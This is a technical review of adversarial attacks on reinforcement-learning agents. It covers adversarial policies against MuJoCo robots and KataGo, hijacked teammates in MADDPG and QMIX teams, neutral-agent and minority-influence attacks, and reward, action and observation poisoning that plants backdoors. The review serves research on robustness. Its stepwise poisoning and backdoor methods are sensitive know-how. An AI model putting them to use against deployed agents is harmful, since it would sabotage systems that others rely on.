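An attacker who controls only the prey can still influence the predators, because every predator observes where the prey goes.

Freezing the predators turns the search for an adversarial policy into a single-agent problem, and the reduction takes one line. In the full game, the next state s′ depends on the attacker's action $a_\alpha$ and the victim's action $a_v$. With the victim's policy $\pi_v$ fixed, averaging over the victim's action leaves a rule that depends only on the attacker's:

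$$P_\alpha(s'\mid s,a_\alpha)=\sum_{a_v}\pi_v(a_v\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_v).$$

The attacker's reward reduces in the same way, and the victim becomes part of the attacker's environment. Against DDPG or MADDPG predators, the sum over the victim's actions has only one term because their actors are deterministic. The attacker never has to compute this sum, since each practice game samples the victim's actions. The attack therefore requires enough games, but no access to the victim's weights, gradients or critic.

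If the victim has memory, its next action also depends on an internal state that the attacker cannot see, so the attacker's problem becomes partially observable. If the attacker controls two prey instead of one, holding the predators' policies fixed leaves a cooperative problem for two agents, which the attacker can solve with a multi-agent algorithm such as MADDPG.

The reduction does not guarantee that the attacker wins. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy secures a certain expected result, the value of the game, against every possible opponent. The exploitability of a victim is how much more than this the best opponent can get:

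$$E(\pi_v)=\max_{\pi_\alpha}J_\alpha(\pi_\alpha,\pi_v)-J_\alpha^*,$$

where $J_\alpha$ is the attacker's expected return and $J_\alpha^*$ is what the attacker would get if both sides played an equilibrium. Any adversarial policy gives a lower bound on E. Competitive agents usually learn by self-play, against copies or older versions of themselves, and only idealised versions of self-play provably reach an equilibrium. Some exploitability is therefore to be expected in any complicated game. It is less obvious that an attacker could find it cheaply, or that the winning behaviour would look nothing like good play.

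### The opponent that wins lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that play two-player games in MuJoCo. The victims came from a public collection by Bansal and colleagues, who had trained them with PPO by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. The attacker also trained with PPO, but for only 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

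In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner, the victim, has to get past a humanoid blocker. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, and the adversarial blocker stopped it in 86%. The adversarial blocker drops to the ground and stays there in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout, the adversarial goalkeeper doesn't stand up either, yet it beat the median victim more often than any normal goalkeeper did.

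In sumo, a player who falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best normal opponents did.

The attack did much worse in sumo between four-legged "ants". Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the ant having fewer joint positions through which the adversary can influence what the victim observes, 15 compared with 24 for a humanoid. But an ant's four legs also make it more stable, so confusing it is less likely to make it fall.

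### Confused or outplayed?

An opponent can win often by confusing the victim or by playing well, and a high win rate alone does not show which. To separate the two, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from the victim. They replaced the opponent's position in the victim's observation with a constant value typical of the start of a game, and left the opponent itself unchanged.

The blinded runner lost 78% of games against the normal blocker, up from 47% when it could see its opponent, but it won 99% against the adversary. Nearly all of the adversary's success therefore depended on the runner seeing it.

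An opponent must do more than behave unusually to defeat the victim. In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker that moved at random and one that stayed still each won less than 1% of games. Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the victim network's activations during normal games. Under this model, the activations were least likely when the victim faced the adversary, but only slightly more likely when it faced the random opponent. Both opponents pushed the activations well outside their usual range, but only the adversary, which was trained to win, made the victim fall. Unusual activations are therefore weak evidence of how an attack works.

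In Kick and Defend, goalkeepers that acted randomly or stayed still won 30 to 50% of games, presumably because the kicker often misses on its own. Any other goalkeeper's win rate has to be compared with that baseline.

A stronger victim is not necessarily a safer one, as attacks on the Go program KataGo show. KataGo plays far better than any human. It is not a PPO or DDPG agent, but learns by self-play combined with a search through possible moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary by querying KataGo's network, without access to its weights, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. It tricks KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. Amateurs beat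 this adversary easily, so it wins by exploiting one weakness rather than by playing well. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on positions from the attack, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. Newly trained adversaries beat all three. A KataGo network from May 2024 that had trained on attack positions still lost 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move. The victim trained over nine rounds lost 81% at 512 positions per move to an adversary trained with under 5% of its compute.

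### When the game is not zero-sum

The attacks on the robots maximise the adversary's own reward. This harms the victim only to the extent that one side's gain is the other's loss, and many games are not zero-sum. Suppose the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and both players receive −1 for a draw to discourage stalling. An adversary that is about to lose gains nothing by forcing a draw, although a draw would lower the victim's reward from 1 to −1.

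Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (a different group from the one that built SAJA), therefore changed the objective to the difference between the two players' expected returns:

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\;V^{\alpha}(s)-V^{v}(s).$$

In the example, a win is now worth 2, a draw 0 and a loss −2, so forcing a draw becomes worth learning. In a strictly zero-sum game, $V^v=-V^\alpha$, so the objective is twice the old one and the best policy is unchanged.

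The attacker now has to estimate the victim's return without access to the victim's observations or critic. This is also possible because the victim's policy $\pi_v$ is frozen, so its expected return depends only on the state and on what the adversary does. The attacker can therefore train a second critic on the victim's rewards. It then updates the adversary's policy with a form of PPO that uses both critics to raise the probability of actions that are good for the adversary and bad for the victim. The attacker must know the victim's reward at each step, which is plausible in a game with a public score and less so elsewhere.

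In StarCraft II, where players earn many intermediate rewards that do not come at the opponent's expense, the new objective raised the adversary's win rate from 31% to 98%. The gains in the MuJoCo games were smaller. Guo and colleagues repeated the blinding test on both attacks and recorded how often the victim won or drew:

| Game | New attack: victim sees (%) | New attack: victim blinded (%) | Older attack: victim sees (%) | Older attack: victim blinded (%) |
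|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kick and Defend | 14 | 94 | 45 | 97 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 26 | 98 | 48 | 97 |
| Sumo, humanoids | 53 | 67 | 65 | 68 |
| Sumo, ants | 86 | 87 | 91 | 95 |
| StarCraft II | 2 | 24 | 64 | 98 |

The victims in the top two rows recover almost completely when blinded, so confusion explains most of their losses. Blinding changes nothing in ant sumo because the adversary exploits a loophole in the rules. Under Guo and colleagues' rules, a match is a draw if a player falls without having touched the opponent, and the adversary learned to jump to the ground. It avoided losing in about 88% of matches but won only about 14%, so roughly three-quarters were draws.

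The StarCraft II results are harder to interpret. The blinded victim does very well against the older attack, so blindness alone doesn't cripple it, but it still loses about three-quarters of its games against the new one. Guo and colleagues take the limited recovery as a sign that their attack is stronger, but it also fits an adversary that has learned to fight well. Recovery after blinding shows that the victim was being confused, but a victim that doesn't recover may have been outplayed, or may have needed its sight to fend off a real attack.

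The table also shows how much results can vary for the same method. In Guo and colleagues' rerun, the older attack won about 52% of games in You Shall Not Pass, while Gleave and colleagues reported 86%. Selection may explain part of the gap, since the 86% comes from the best of five training runs.

### A prey that sees only part of the game

Each victim in these experiments was a single agent, and none was trained with DDPG or MADDPG. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, attacked teams of two or three predators trained with each algorithm in the particle environment. The attacker controlled one to four prey, trained with the same algorithm as the predators. Ma and colleagues also limited the attacker's view, either by masking observations at random or by hiding predators beyond a certain distance. In the related World Communication task, a forest hides the agents inside it.

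A prey that sees all three predators needs to respond differently from one that sees none, and a single policy may learn neither response well. SUB-PLAY therefore splits the game into subgames by how many predators the prey can see. N predators give N + 1 subgames, each with its own policy and replay buffer. During the attack, the prey switches to the policy for the number of predators it currently sees.

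Some of these subgames are rare. If the prey sees each predator independently with probability μ, it sees exactly k of them with probability

$$O_k=\binom{N}{k}\mu^k(1-\mu)^{N-k}.$$

For three predators and μ = 0.75, the prey sees none of them only 1.6% of the time, which leaves little experience for training that policy. SUB-PLAY fills the gap by copying records between buffers. A record from subgame j enters the buffer of a rare subgame k with probability

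$$D_{j\to k}=\mathrm{clip}\big((\lambda-O_k+\sigma)^{|j-k|/\sqrt{N+1}},\,0,\,1\big),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the shares $O_k$ and λ is a constant, 0.5 in these experiments. Rare subgames receive more copies, mostly from similar ones. In one setting the shares were 0.04, 0.08, 0.24 and 0.65. The formula then sends the rarest buffer roughly 85% of the records from its nearest neighbour, and 60% of those from the subgame where all the predators are visible.

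A further component tests each subgame's policy as training proceeds and replaces the stored version only when a new one scores better. Ma and colleagues measured the catch rate, which is the share of episodes in which the predators catch a prey, and the number of collisions per episode. For MADDPG on both sides, with two preys and three predators, the results were as follows (catch rate / collisions):

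| How the preys choose their moves | 25% of view masked | Sight limited to 0.5 | Forest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed speed, random turns after collisions | 0.900 / 12.6 | 0.942 / 13.5 | 0.837 / 10.0 |
| Self-play | 0.920 / 14.3 | 0.936 / 14.3 | 0.704 / 4.5 |
| Ordinary attack on frozen predators | 0.782 / 7.8 | 0.728 / 6.2 | 0.718 / 3.8 |
| Subgames only | 0.830 / 8.4 | 0.765 / 6.3 | 0.835 / 6.6 |
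| Subgames and copied records | 0.617 / 3.7 | 0.700 / 6.6 | 0.688 / 3.3 |
| Subgames and best-policy selection | 0.731 / 6.1 | 0.735 / 6.1 | 0.561 / 1.6 |
| Full SUB-PLAY | 0.579 / 3.1 | 0.563 / 3.1 | 0.489 / 1.4 |

The full method defeated the predators most often in every column and took only about 2.4% of the time needed to train the victims. When both predators and preys used DDPG and 25% of the view was masked, the catch rate fell further, to 0.401. This doesn't show that DDPG predators are weaker, because the preys changed too.

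Dividing the game into subgames on its own raised the catch rate above that of the ordinary attack in all three columns. Copying records helped most under random masking, and selecting the best policy helped most in the forest.

The table does not include the ordinary attack with best-policy selection added. Another result suggests that this combination would do well. When the prey has a complete view, only one subgame occurs, so SUB-PLAY reduces to ordinary training plus selection, and it still held the catch rate to 0.626 and collisions to 3.3. Some of the advantage credited to the subgames may therefore come from keeping the best policy found during training.

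Ma and colleagues also compared SUB-PLAY with adapted versions of the attacks by Guo and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. SUB-PLAY had the lowest catch rate in 65 of 100 settings, compared with 11 for Guo and colleagues' difference objective and 22 for the schedule of increasingly strong opponents from Wang and colleagues' KataGo method. The difference objective's poor result is not very surprising, since predators and prey already have nearly opposite rewards.

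#### Did the preys confuse the predators?

The trained preys rush to the edge of the map at full speed from different directions, then stay there and try to slip past any predator that comes near. Ma and colleagues attribute the preys' success to their greater speed. The preys probably don't confuse the predators the way the fallen blocker confused the runner. Even preys that could not see the predators held the catch rate to 0.638, so much of the benefit does not require reacting to the predators.

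However, the prey's learned behaviour was at least partly specific to predators trained by reinforcement learning. Predators that followed a simple script caught the trained prey slightly more often than they caught prey that turned at random (0.307 against 0.261 with 25% of the view masked), although with fewer collisions.

Ma and colleagues also show that the adversarial preys produce unusual activations in the predators' networks, but a harmless random opponent did the same to the humanoid runner. Hiding the preys would not show whether they win by confusing the predators either, because a predator has to see its prey to catch it, whereas the runner could reach the finish line without seeing the blocker. A better control would be a prey scripted to run to the edge at full speed. If it escaped as often as the trained prey, the result could be explained by the predators being poor at ordinary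 pursuit, without any confusion.

### Attacks by bystanders

An attacker may not need to play on the opposing side. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained neutral agents that share the victims' environment but have no part in their task. The victims and attackers used value-based methods such as QMIX and DQN, so the results don't directly concern actor-critic agents. Peng and colleagues left transfer to victims trained with other algorithms for future work.

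A bystander has no natural reward for making somebody else fail, and it may not know the victims' rewards either. Peng and colleagues therefore built a reward from ways in which the victims can fail, mainly by suffering damage or by running out of time. Measuring these at every step would require a view of the whole game. Instead, a recurrent network M estimates a reward $M(o_t)$ from the neutral agents' own observations, and trains on the outcome of the episode, R:

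$$L=\Big(R-\sum_{t}M(o_t)\Big)^2.$$

The attacker then only has to find out at the end of an episode whether the victims succeeded, and the network spreads that result over the steps that led to it.

On four StarCraft maps, the victims' win rates fell from 95–100% to 0–10%. In simulated driving, the success rate fell from 100% to 12% on a highway with three attacking cars, and from 72% to 28% at an intersection.

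On two of the maps, the neutral units seem to have done more than get in the way. Neutral agents trained with a more traditional reward lowered the win rate by only about 20% and 15%, whereas those trained with the new reward lowered it by about 80% on both maps, so the presence of extra units explains little of the effect. On a harder map, where six units fight eight, both rewards lowered the win rate by about 90%, so it is unclear whether the neutral units needed to learn anything in particular. The highway result is also ambiguous. The new reward did much better there, but three cars can also stop traffic by braking side by side, which would be a successful attack but wouldn't reveal a flaw in the victims' networks.

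## How much damage can one compromised teammate do?

A compromised teammate can disrupt a team more easily than a neutral agent outside it can, because the other members rely on the teammate to do part of the work and use its position to choose their own actions.

MADDPG's training creates this reliance. Because the centralised critic scores everyone's actions together, predator 1 learns a good response to the particular teammates it trains with. If predator 2 always goes left round an obstacle, predator 1 learns to go right and rarely experiences a case in which nobody goes left. MAPPO has the same gap, since its agents also train only with one another. The attacker here arrives after training has finished, whereas a bad teammate present during training would be a form of poisoning.

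The possible damage depends on how the task combines the agents' efforts. In Lowe and colleagues' matching game, all N agents must pick the same action, so one deviating agent eliminates the whole reward regardless of team size. If each agent instead earns 1/N of the reward on its own, a teammate that stops working reduces the total by 1/N. Most tasks lie between these extremes, so a large loss after one agent fails may be due more to the task than to the training algorithm.

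### Four ways to use a captured agent

Liu and colleagues tested this threat on MADDPG and QMIX. The attacker takes over one agent by intercepting its commands, but does not alter the other agents' networks or sensors. Their policies stay fixed, so the attacker again faces a single-agent problem.

The general aim is to make the teammates, written −m, act differently from how they would have acted if m had behaved normally. Writing $a^{*m}$ for the attacker's action and $a^m$ for the normal one, the attacker maximises

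$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(a_t^{-m}\mid a_t^{m},s_t)\,\Big\|\,p(a_t^{-m}\mid a_t^{*m},s_t)\Big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The formula needs some interpretation for these victims because all the agents act at the same moment, and m's action can therefore only affect what its teammates do at the next step, once they have observed the result. MADDPG's actors are also deterministic, so the divergence between two actions is either zero or infinite. If the attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both actions, the divergence becomes finite and equals their squared distance divided by 2σ².

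Liu and colleagues turned this aim into four strategies. Two of them only spoil m's own work. The random strategy replaces m's action with one from a random policy at a chosen share of steps. The timed strategy chooses its moments by computing

$$c(s)=\max_a\pi_m(s,a)-\min_a\pi_m(s,a)$$

and intervenes when c passes a threshold. A large value means that m strongly prefers one action, which suggests that the choice matters. The calculation needs a score for each of several actions, so it doesn't carry over directly to an actor that outputs a single continuous action.

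The other two strategies target the teammates, and both use DDPG to train a policy for m. The counterfactual strategy rewards that policy for making the teammates' behaviour diverge over the next several steps. The zero-sum strategy rewards it for lowering the whole team's reward. The difference matters because changing the teammates' behaviour doesn't always make it worse.

The white-box attacker can calculate all this directly, while the black-box attacker has to build its surrogates from recorded play. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain m's behaviour. Behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on recorded decisions, trains a network to imitate the teammates, and another network learns to predict the next state. The attacker refines the imitation with

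$$\rho(a^{-m}\mid s,a^m)\propto\exp\big(Q(s,a^m,a^{-m})-Q(s,a^m)\big),$$

where Q comes from the inferred reward. This gives more probability to teammate actions that suit m's goals, which is reasonable for a cooperative team because its members want the same thing.

### What happened to the teams

The MADDPG victims were three agents in cooperative navigation and two in physical deception. The QMIX victims were three StarCraft marines fighting three others. Each pair of numbers below gives the white-box result and then the black-box result. The physical deception numbers are distances from the target to the nearest cooperating agent, so higher numbers are worse for the team.

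| Task and measure | No attack | Steps attacked | Random | Timed | Counterfactual | Zero-sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cooperative navigation, landmarks occupied | 1.611 | 25% | 1.311 / 1.325 | 1.308 / 1.333 | 1.007 / 1.150 | 1.102 / 1.090 |
| Cooperative navigation, landmarks occupied | 1.611 | 100% | 0.502 / 0.502 | 0.562 / 0.688 | 0.489 / 0.547 | 0.573 / 0.519 |
| Physical deception, distance | 0.163 | 25% | 0.225 / 0.200 | 0.418 / 0.343 | 0.196 / 0.182 | 0.188 / 0.175 |
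| Physical deception, distance | 0.163 | 100% | 0.540 / 0.654 | 0.688 / 0.680 | 0.427 / 0.412 | 0.423 / 0.356 |
| StarCraft, games won (%) | 95.5 | 25% | 32.0 / 47.5 | 18.0 / 13.5 | 19.0 / 13.5 | 21.0 / 52.8 |
| StarCraft, games won (%) | 95.5 | 100% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

One compromised agent did a lot of damage in all three tasks. At the full attack rate, the navigation team covered about 0.5 of its three landmarks, down from 1.6. In StarCraft, timed attacks on a quarter of the steps cut the win rate from 95.5% to 18%.

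The differences between strategies are harder to trust because the results have no error bars. The random strategy offers a rough check on the noise, since it picks actions without using the victims' weights and its white-box and black-box results should therefore agree. They differ by up to 0.165 landmarks in navigation (when the attacker intervenes in 75% of steps) and by 15.5 percentage points in StarCraft. When the attacker intervenes in every step in navigation, the four white-box strategies are within 0.084 landmarks of one another, well within that variation, so random actions appear to have done as much harm there as trained ones.

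At a 25% attack rate, the trained strategies did better. The counterfactual attack reduced the navigation team's landmark count by 0.60, twice as much as random actions did, and the zero-sum attack reduced it by 0.51. Both also beat random actions in the black-box version. Training seems to help most when the attacker can intervene only occasionally.

Liu and colleagues found that the timed strategy lowered the team's reward most at high attack rates, and attributed this to its timing. Timing can't explain the results at the full rate, because the attacker then intervenes at every step. Any real difference there must come from which actions the attacker substitutes. Timing may well have helped at the 25% rate in StarCraft, where both timed results are clearly lower than both random ones.

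In physical deception, the two strategies aimed at teammates did less harm than random actions at every attack rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors in the cloned policies weakened the counterfactual attack, but it was also weak in the white-box version, where the attacker had the real policies. The zero-sum strategy aims to minimise the team's reward. An attacker that achieved this would do at least as much harm as random actions, since it could choose the same actions. Yet Liu and colleagues report that this strategy was among the two that lowered the reward least. DDPG evidently didn't find the best attack, so these results understate what a capable attacker could do.

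The choice of measure also affects how bad the damage looks. In navigation, the timed attack at the full rate lowered the reward by 33% but the number of occupied landmarks by 65%. The StarCraft win rate is even more sensitive, since a small loss of fighting strength can turn a narrow win into a defeat. These scores can't rank QMIX against MADDPG, because the two algorithms were never tested on the same task and the sensitivity of the win rate makes the QMIX team look more fragile.

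### Lost work and misled teammates

A compromised teammate can hurt the team by no longer doing its share, or by leading the others into mistakes. To separate the two, a tester could replace the compromised teammate with a "ghost". The ghost appears in the other agents' observations and moves exactly as the normal agent would, but it can't cover landmarks, shoot or bump into anyone. Writing J for the team's expected return in each condition,

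$$J_{\text{normal}}-J_{\text{attack}}=\big(J_{\text{normal}}-J_{\text{ghost}}\big)+\big(J_{\text{ghost}}-J_{\text{attack}}\big).$$

The first bracket is the lost contribution, because the teammates still see what they expect. The second bracket is the harm the attacker does through its visible behaviour and any physical obstruction. It could be negative if the teammates noticed the problem and made up for some of the lost work.

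Liu and colleagues did not run this test, but their landmark counts allow a rough estimate. The normal team covered 1.611 landmarks, or 0.537 per agent if the three contributed equally. Two unaffected agents would then have covered about 1.07, but with the third acting randomly at every step, the whole team covered only 0.502. So roughly half of the total loss of 1.11 landmarks came from the two unattacked agents.

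The estimate assumes equal shares, and part of the loss may come from agents physically bumping into each other. But unequal shares can't easily explain the whole loss, because even if the compromised teammate had previously held a landmark by itself at every step, the team would normally lose only 1.0 when it stopped.

In cooperative navigation, the agents have to divide up the landmarks without talking, and each agent's position is a clue to which landmark it is likely to take. Random actions can therefore mislead teammates too, so the similar results for random and trained attacks don't mean that all the damage came from losing the compromised agent's work. Random movement did not fool the robot runner of Gleave and colleagues, but that runner could reach the finish line without watching its opponent.

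The replays show clearer cases of the compromised agent misleading its teammates. Under the counterfactual attack, it left a landmark just as another agent was arriving at a different one. The other agent then stopped between the two empty landmarks and stayed there for the rest of the episode. In StarCraft, the compromised marine sometimes drew a teammate into starting the fight and then ran away. Under the other strategies, it usually kept its distance until its teammates were dead and then walked into enemy fire, much like the captured Stalker in Lin and colleagues' experiment. That behaviour can work without deception, because two marines will usually lose to three.

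In physical deception, part of the problem was that the partner failed to adapt. The team needs only one agent at the target, so a capable partner could go there when its teammate leaves, but the average distance to the target still rose about fourfold under the timed attack. In other episodes, the compromised teammate abandoned the decoy landmark while its partner stayed on the real one, which revealed the target to the opposing agent. The opponent sometimes stood still instead of going there, so the strange behaviour confused it as well.

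### Adversarial minority influence

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attack designed to mislead teammates. The victims were all MAPPO teams, so the results are direct evidence about PPO-trained actors. The attacker controls one agent and doesn't know the victims' weights. During training in a simulator, it can use the global state and a reward for harming the team. Once deployed, it has only its own observations.

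The attack, AMI for short, needs a measure of how strongly the attacker affects each victim. Li and colleagues start from mutual information, which is the amount that one agent's action reveals about another's. For the attacker's action $a_t^\alpha$ and victim i's next action $a_{t+1}^i$, it is

$$I=H(a_{t+1}^i\mid s_t,\mathbf a_t^v)-H(a_{t+1}^i\mid s_t,\mathbf a_t^v,a_t^\alpha),$$

where $\mathbf a_t^v$ is the list of the victims' current actions and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trouble is that influence in either direction raises this number. The attacker can increase it without changing anybody's behaviour, by choosing actions that match what the victims were going to do anyway. This is also the easier route, since the attacker can still learn and the victims can't. Li and colleagues therefore drop the second term.

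Maximising the first term alone would make the victims' actions as unpredictable as possible, but unpredictable actions need not be the most harmful ones. AMI replaces this goal with a specific target action $\tau_i$ for each victim. A network $p_\phi$, trained on recorded play, predicts how victim i will respond. The influence score is

$$I_t^{\alpha}=\sum_i d\Big(\mathbb E_{\tilde a\sim\pi^\alpha}\big[p_\phi(a_{t+1}^i\mid s_t,\tilde a,\mathbf a_t^v)\big],\ \tau_i\Big),$$

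where d is higher when the predicted response is closer to the target. The average runs over the actions that the attacker's policy might take, so the score mostly rewards the attacker for reaching situations in which its usual behaviour pushes the victims the wrong way.

A second learning agent, called the targeted adversarial oracle, chooses the targets. It sees the global state and trains with PPO to maximise the harm to the team. It has to pick targets that the attacker can actually bring about, because it earns nothing for a disastrous joint action that the victims never take. The attacker also trains with PPO, on the reward

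$$r_t^{\text{AMI}}=r_t^\alpha+\lambda I_t^\alpha.$$

With λ = 0, this reduces to an ordinary adversarial policy like that of Gleave and colleagues. The attacker uses the oracle only during training.

Li and colleagues compared AMI with four earlier attacks on six StarCraft tasks and six simulated-robot tasks, using five training runs each. AMI was the strongest attack in 10 of the 12 tasks. Tests on one task of each kind supported both parts of the design. Restoring the discarded mutual-information term made the attack on a six-jointed robot weaker than the ordinary adversarial policy. The best λ was 0.1 in one task and 1 in the other, and raising it further didn't steadily improve the attack.

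In a battle between ten marines and eleven, the compromised marine lured some of its teammates back at the start. The team split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, so the first group faced the whole opposing force and died before the second could help. The survivors also spread their fire over several enemies instead of killing them one at a time. The oracle's targets for three of the victims fit this pattern. It pushed some of them north while others went east, and later gave them different enemies to shoot at.

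#### The robot test

Li and colleagues also ran the attack on ten e-puck2 robots, small wheeled machines that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. The attacker controlled one of them and tried to maximise the distances between all the robots. Over ten real-world trials per method, AMI scored significantly higher than every other attack.

The photographs of the robots' end positions make it fairly easy to tell the loss of the compromised robot's own work from any misleading of its teammates. Under the other attacks, the compromised robot drove away and the other nine gathered as usual, so its absence spoiled the gathering but it misled nobody. Under AMI, one of the nine left the group and joined the compromised robot. The attack therefore did influence another physical robot, although the other eight still gathered.

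#### Was it influence or the loss of an ally?

Peng and colleagues object that AMI doesn't show whether the victims fail because the attacker influences them or because they have lost an ally. They say that just making one teammate act randomly severely raised the team's failure rate, but they give no figures. Li and colleagues did not compare AMI with a random or idle teammate, so the objection holds for the total damage in the StarCraft tasks.

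Losing one agent's work cannot explain AMI's lead over the other attacks, because each attack takes the same agent away from the team and the loss is roughly the same. Physical obstruction could still explain it, especially in the simulated-robot tasks, where the "teammates" control parts of a single body and a captured joint can push the whole body backwards. Peng and colleagues avoided the problem of lost work by training neutral units that never belonged to the victims' team, but those victims were value-based.

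All these teams had fixed policies when they were attacked. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that when a team trains under attacks on one agent at a time, the other agents can learn to counteract them. Its attack therefore targets one agent first and then the teammates that respond to help.

### Coordination can fail without an attacker

Cooperating agents can fail as a team because their choices are incompatible, even though each agent takes the action it rates best. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) calls this a coordination failure. For example, two agents might head for the same landmark. These failures matter for measuring attacks because a compromised teammate may only need to steer the team into a situation it already handles badly.

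The test looks for starting positions in which the agents disagree about how well the episode will go. It adds up the differences between their highest Q-values,

$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\big|\max_a Q_i(o_i,a)-\max_a Q_j(o_j,a)\big|,$$

and runs an episode only when D is unusually large. The tested teams all used deep Q-learning, and no agent was compromised. Gross and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if its reward fell within the worst 5% for random starting positions. In the speaker–listener task, with separately trained agents, a genetic search for bad starting positions raised the failure rate to 10.8%. Adding the disagreement test raised it to 22.7%. The test can also backfire. In cooperative navigation with three agents sharing one network, the positions it selected from a random sample failed only 3.4% of the time.

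This work also has an attribution problem, because a low reward could mean either that the agents made incompatible choices or that one of them played badly. The test can't be applied directly to actor-critic teams, because MAPPO agents that share one critic have no separate estimates to compare, and MADDPG's critics score only joint actions. Gross and colleagues suggest comparing the MADDPG critics at the joint action the actors choose, but they have not tested this.

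## How does poisoning during training work?

A poisoning attack takes place while the team is still learning, unlike the attacks described so far, which exploit what a team has already learned. *Model and Method* argues that attacks on trained cooperative teams may look stronger than they are, because the learner never had a chance to see the attacker and adapt. A poisoning attack lets the learner adapt and relies on that adaptation to harm the team.

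In the chase, reward poisoning might turn a catch into a penalty. Under action poisoning, predator 2 chooses left but moves right, then learns from the result. Observation poisoning changes the recorded positions and velocities.

An attacker can use any of these means to plant a backdoor, a bad behaviour that stays hidden until its trigger appears. Ordinary poisoning makes the policy worse in general, which the operator may notice in the first test. To plant a backdoor, the attacker has to teach the policy the bad behaviour without harming its normal performance.

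### One corrupted record

The effect of a corrupted record depends on how the learner uses it. The following account is inferred from the update rules, not from experiments.

If an attacker adds Δ to the reward in some of the records in DDPG's replay buffer, the critic's target for those records changes from y to y + Δ. The critic minimises squared error, which pulls its estimate towards the average target among similar records. If a share p of the records near (s, a) are poisoned, its estimate there shifts by about pΔ. The effect therefore depends on the share of poisoned records among similar ones. A few thousand poisoned records may be a tiny part of the buffer but most of its records of a rare situation, such as the last moment before a catch.

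The actor's updates depend only on the slope of Q with respect to the action. If the attacker adds the same Δ whatever predator 2 does in state s, Q shifts equally for every action there, and the actor's choice in s doesn't change. But the targets for earlier states contain γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)), so the error spreads backwards, multiplied by γ at each step, and the predator learns to seek or avoid s.

With action poisoning, the learner usually stores the action it chose together with the consequences of a different one. For example, predator 2 records that it went left and missed the prey, when it actually went right. In MADDPG, this false record affects every critic, because each critic takes all the agents' actions as input. In IPPO, predator 1's own records remain accurate, because it sees how predator 2 actually moved, which looks like a teammate playing badly.

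An attacker can exploit the critic's value estimates by changing the next observation s′. If a bad move appears to lead to a position beside the prey, training credits the move with the high value that the critic assigns to that position. The attacker doesn't have to change the reward, but the false gain is limited by the highest value that the critic already assigns to any state.

In PPO, changing the reward at step t by Δ immediately changes the advantage of the action k steps earlier by $(\gamma\lambda)^k\Delta$. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the advantage of the action 11 steps earlier changes by about half of Δ. One false reward can therefore change the credit given to a whole sequence of actions. In DDPG, a false reward directly changes one target, and its effect spreads as the critic learns.

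### Ten thousand poisoned steps

Suppose the attacker controls the data for 10,000 steps and then loses access, and DDPG's buffer is already full with a million records. The poisoned records then make up 1% of the buffer, and on average 1% of every sample, until new records overwrite them a million steps later. With samples of 64 records and one update per step, about 47% of the updates include at least one poisoned record. Each poisoned record is used about 64 times, for a total of about 640,000 uses.

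The timing of the attack matters a great deal. If it covers the first 10,000 steps of training and updates start immediately, the buffer at first contains only poisoned records. Their share is still 10% at step 100,000 and doesn't fall to 1% until step one million. With this timing, training uses the same 10,000 records about 3.6 million times in total.

PPO, by contrast, trains on each batch of records for one round of updates and then discards it. If each batch holds 2,048 steps and PPO passes over it ten times, 10,000 poisoned steps fill four batches and most of a fifth. PPO then uses the poisoned steps 100,000 times in total, all within five rounds of updates.

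This suggests that PPO should suffer a sharper drop and DDPG a shallower but longer one. But when PPO discards the poisoned records, it doesn't undo what the actor learned from them. It collects its next batch with the damaged actor, and predators that have learned to avoid the prey will see few of the catches that could correct them. DDPG's buffer keeps the poisoned records, but it also still holds 990,000 clean records of better hunting that can help the actor recover. PPO's clipping also discourages large changes in a single round, though the changes from five poisoned rounds in a row can add up.

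A direct test would poison both kinds of learner for the same period, stop, and track their recovery. The experiments below don't do this, though some use both kinds.

### Reward poisoning across algorithms

In the closest comparison, *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Xu, Zeng and Singh attacked DDPG, PPO and two relatives of DDPG (TD3 and SAC) on simulated robots. The attacker sees each state, action and reward but knows neither the learning algorithm nor the rules of the environment.

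The attacker changes the problem that the agent learns to solve. Subtracting a constant from randomly chosen rewards works poorly, because in episodes of fixed length it lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount. Xu and colleagues generate a random policy π† and penalise the agent according to how close its action is to the one π† would take. In the "action evasion" attack, the penalty applies when the action is within a set distance of π†(s), so the agent learns to avoid a random region of actions in every state. In a maze with one correct turn at each junction, that region eventually covers a turn the agent needs. In the "action inducing" attack, the penalty applies outside that distance, so the agent learns to copy the random policy.

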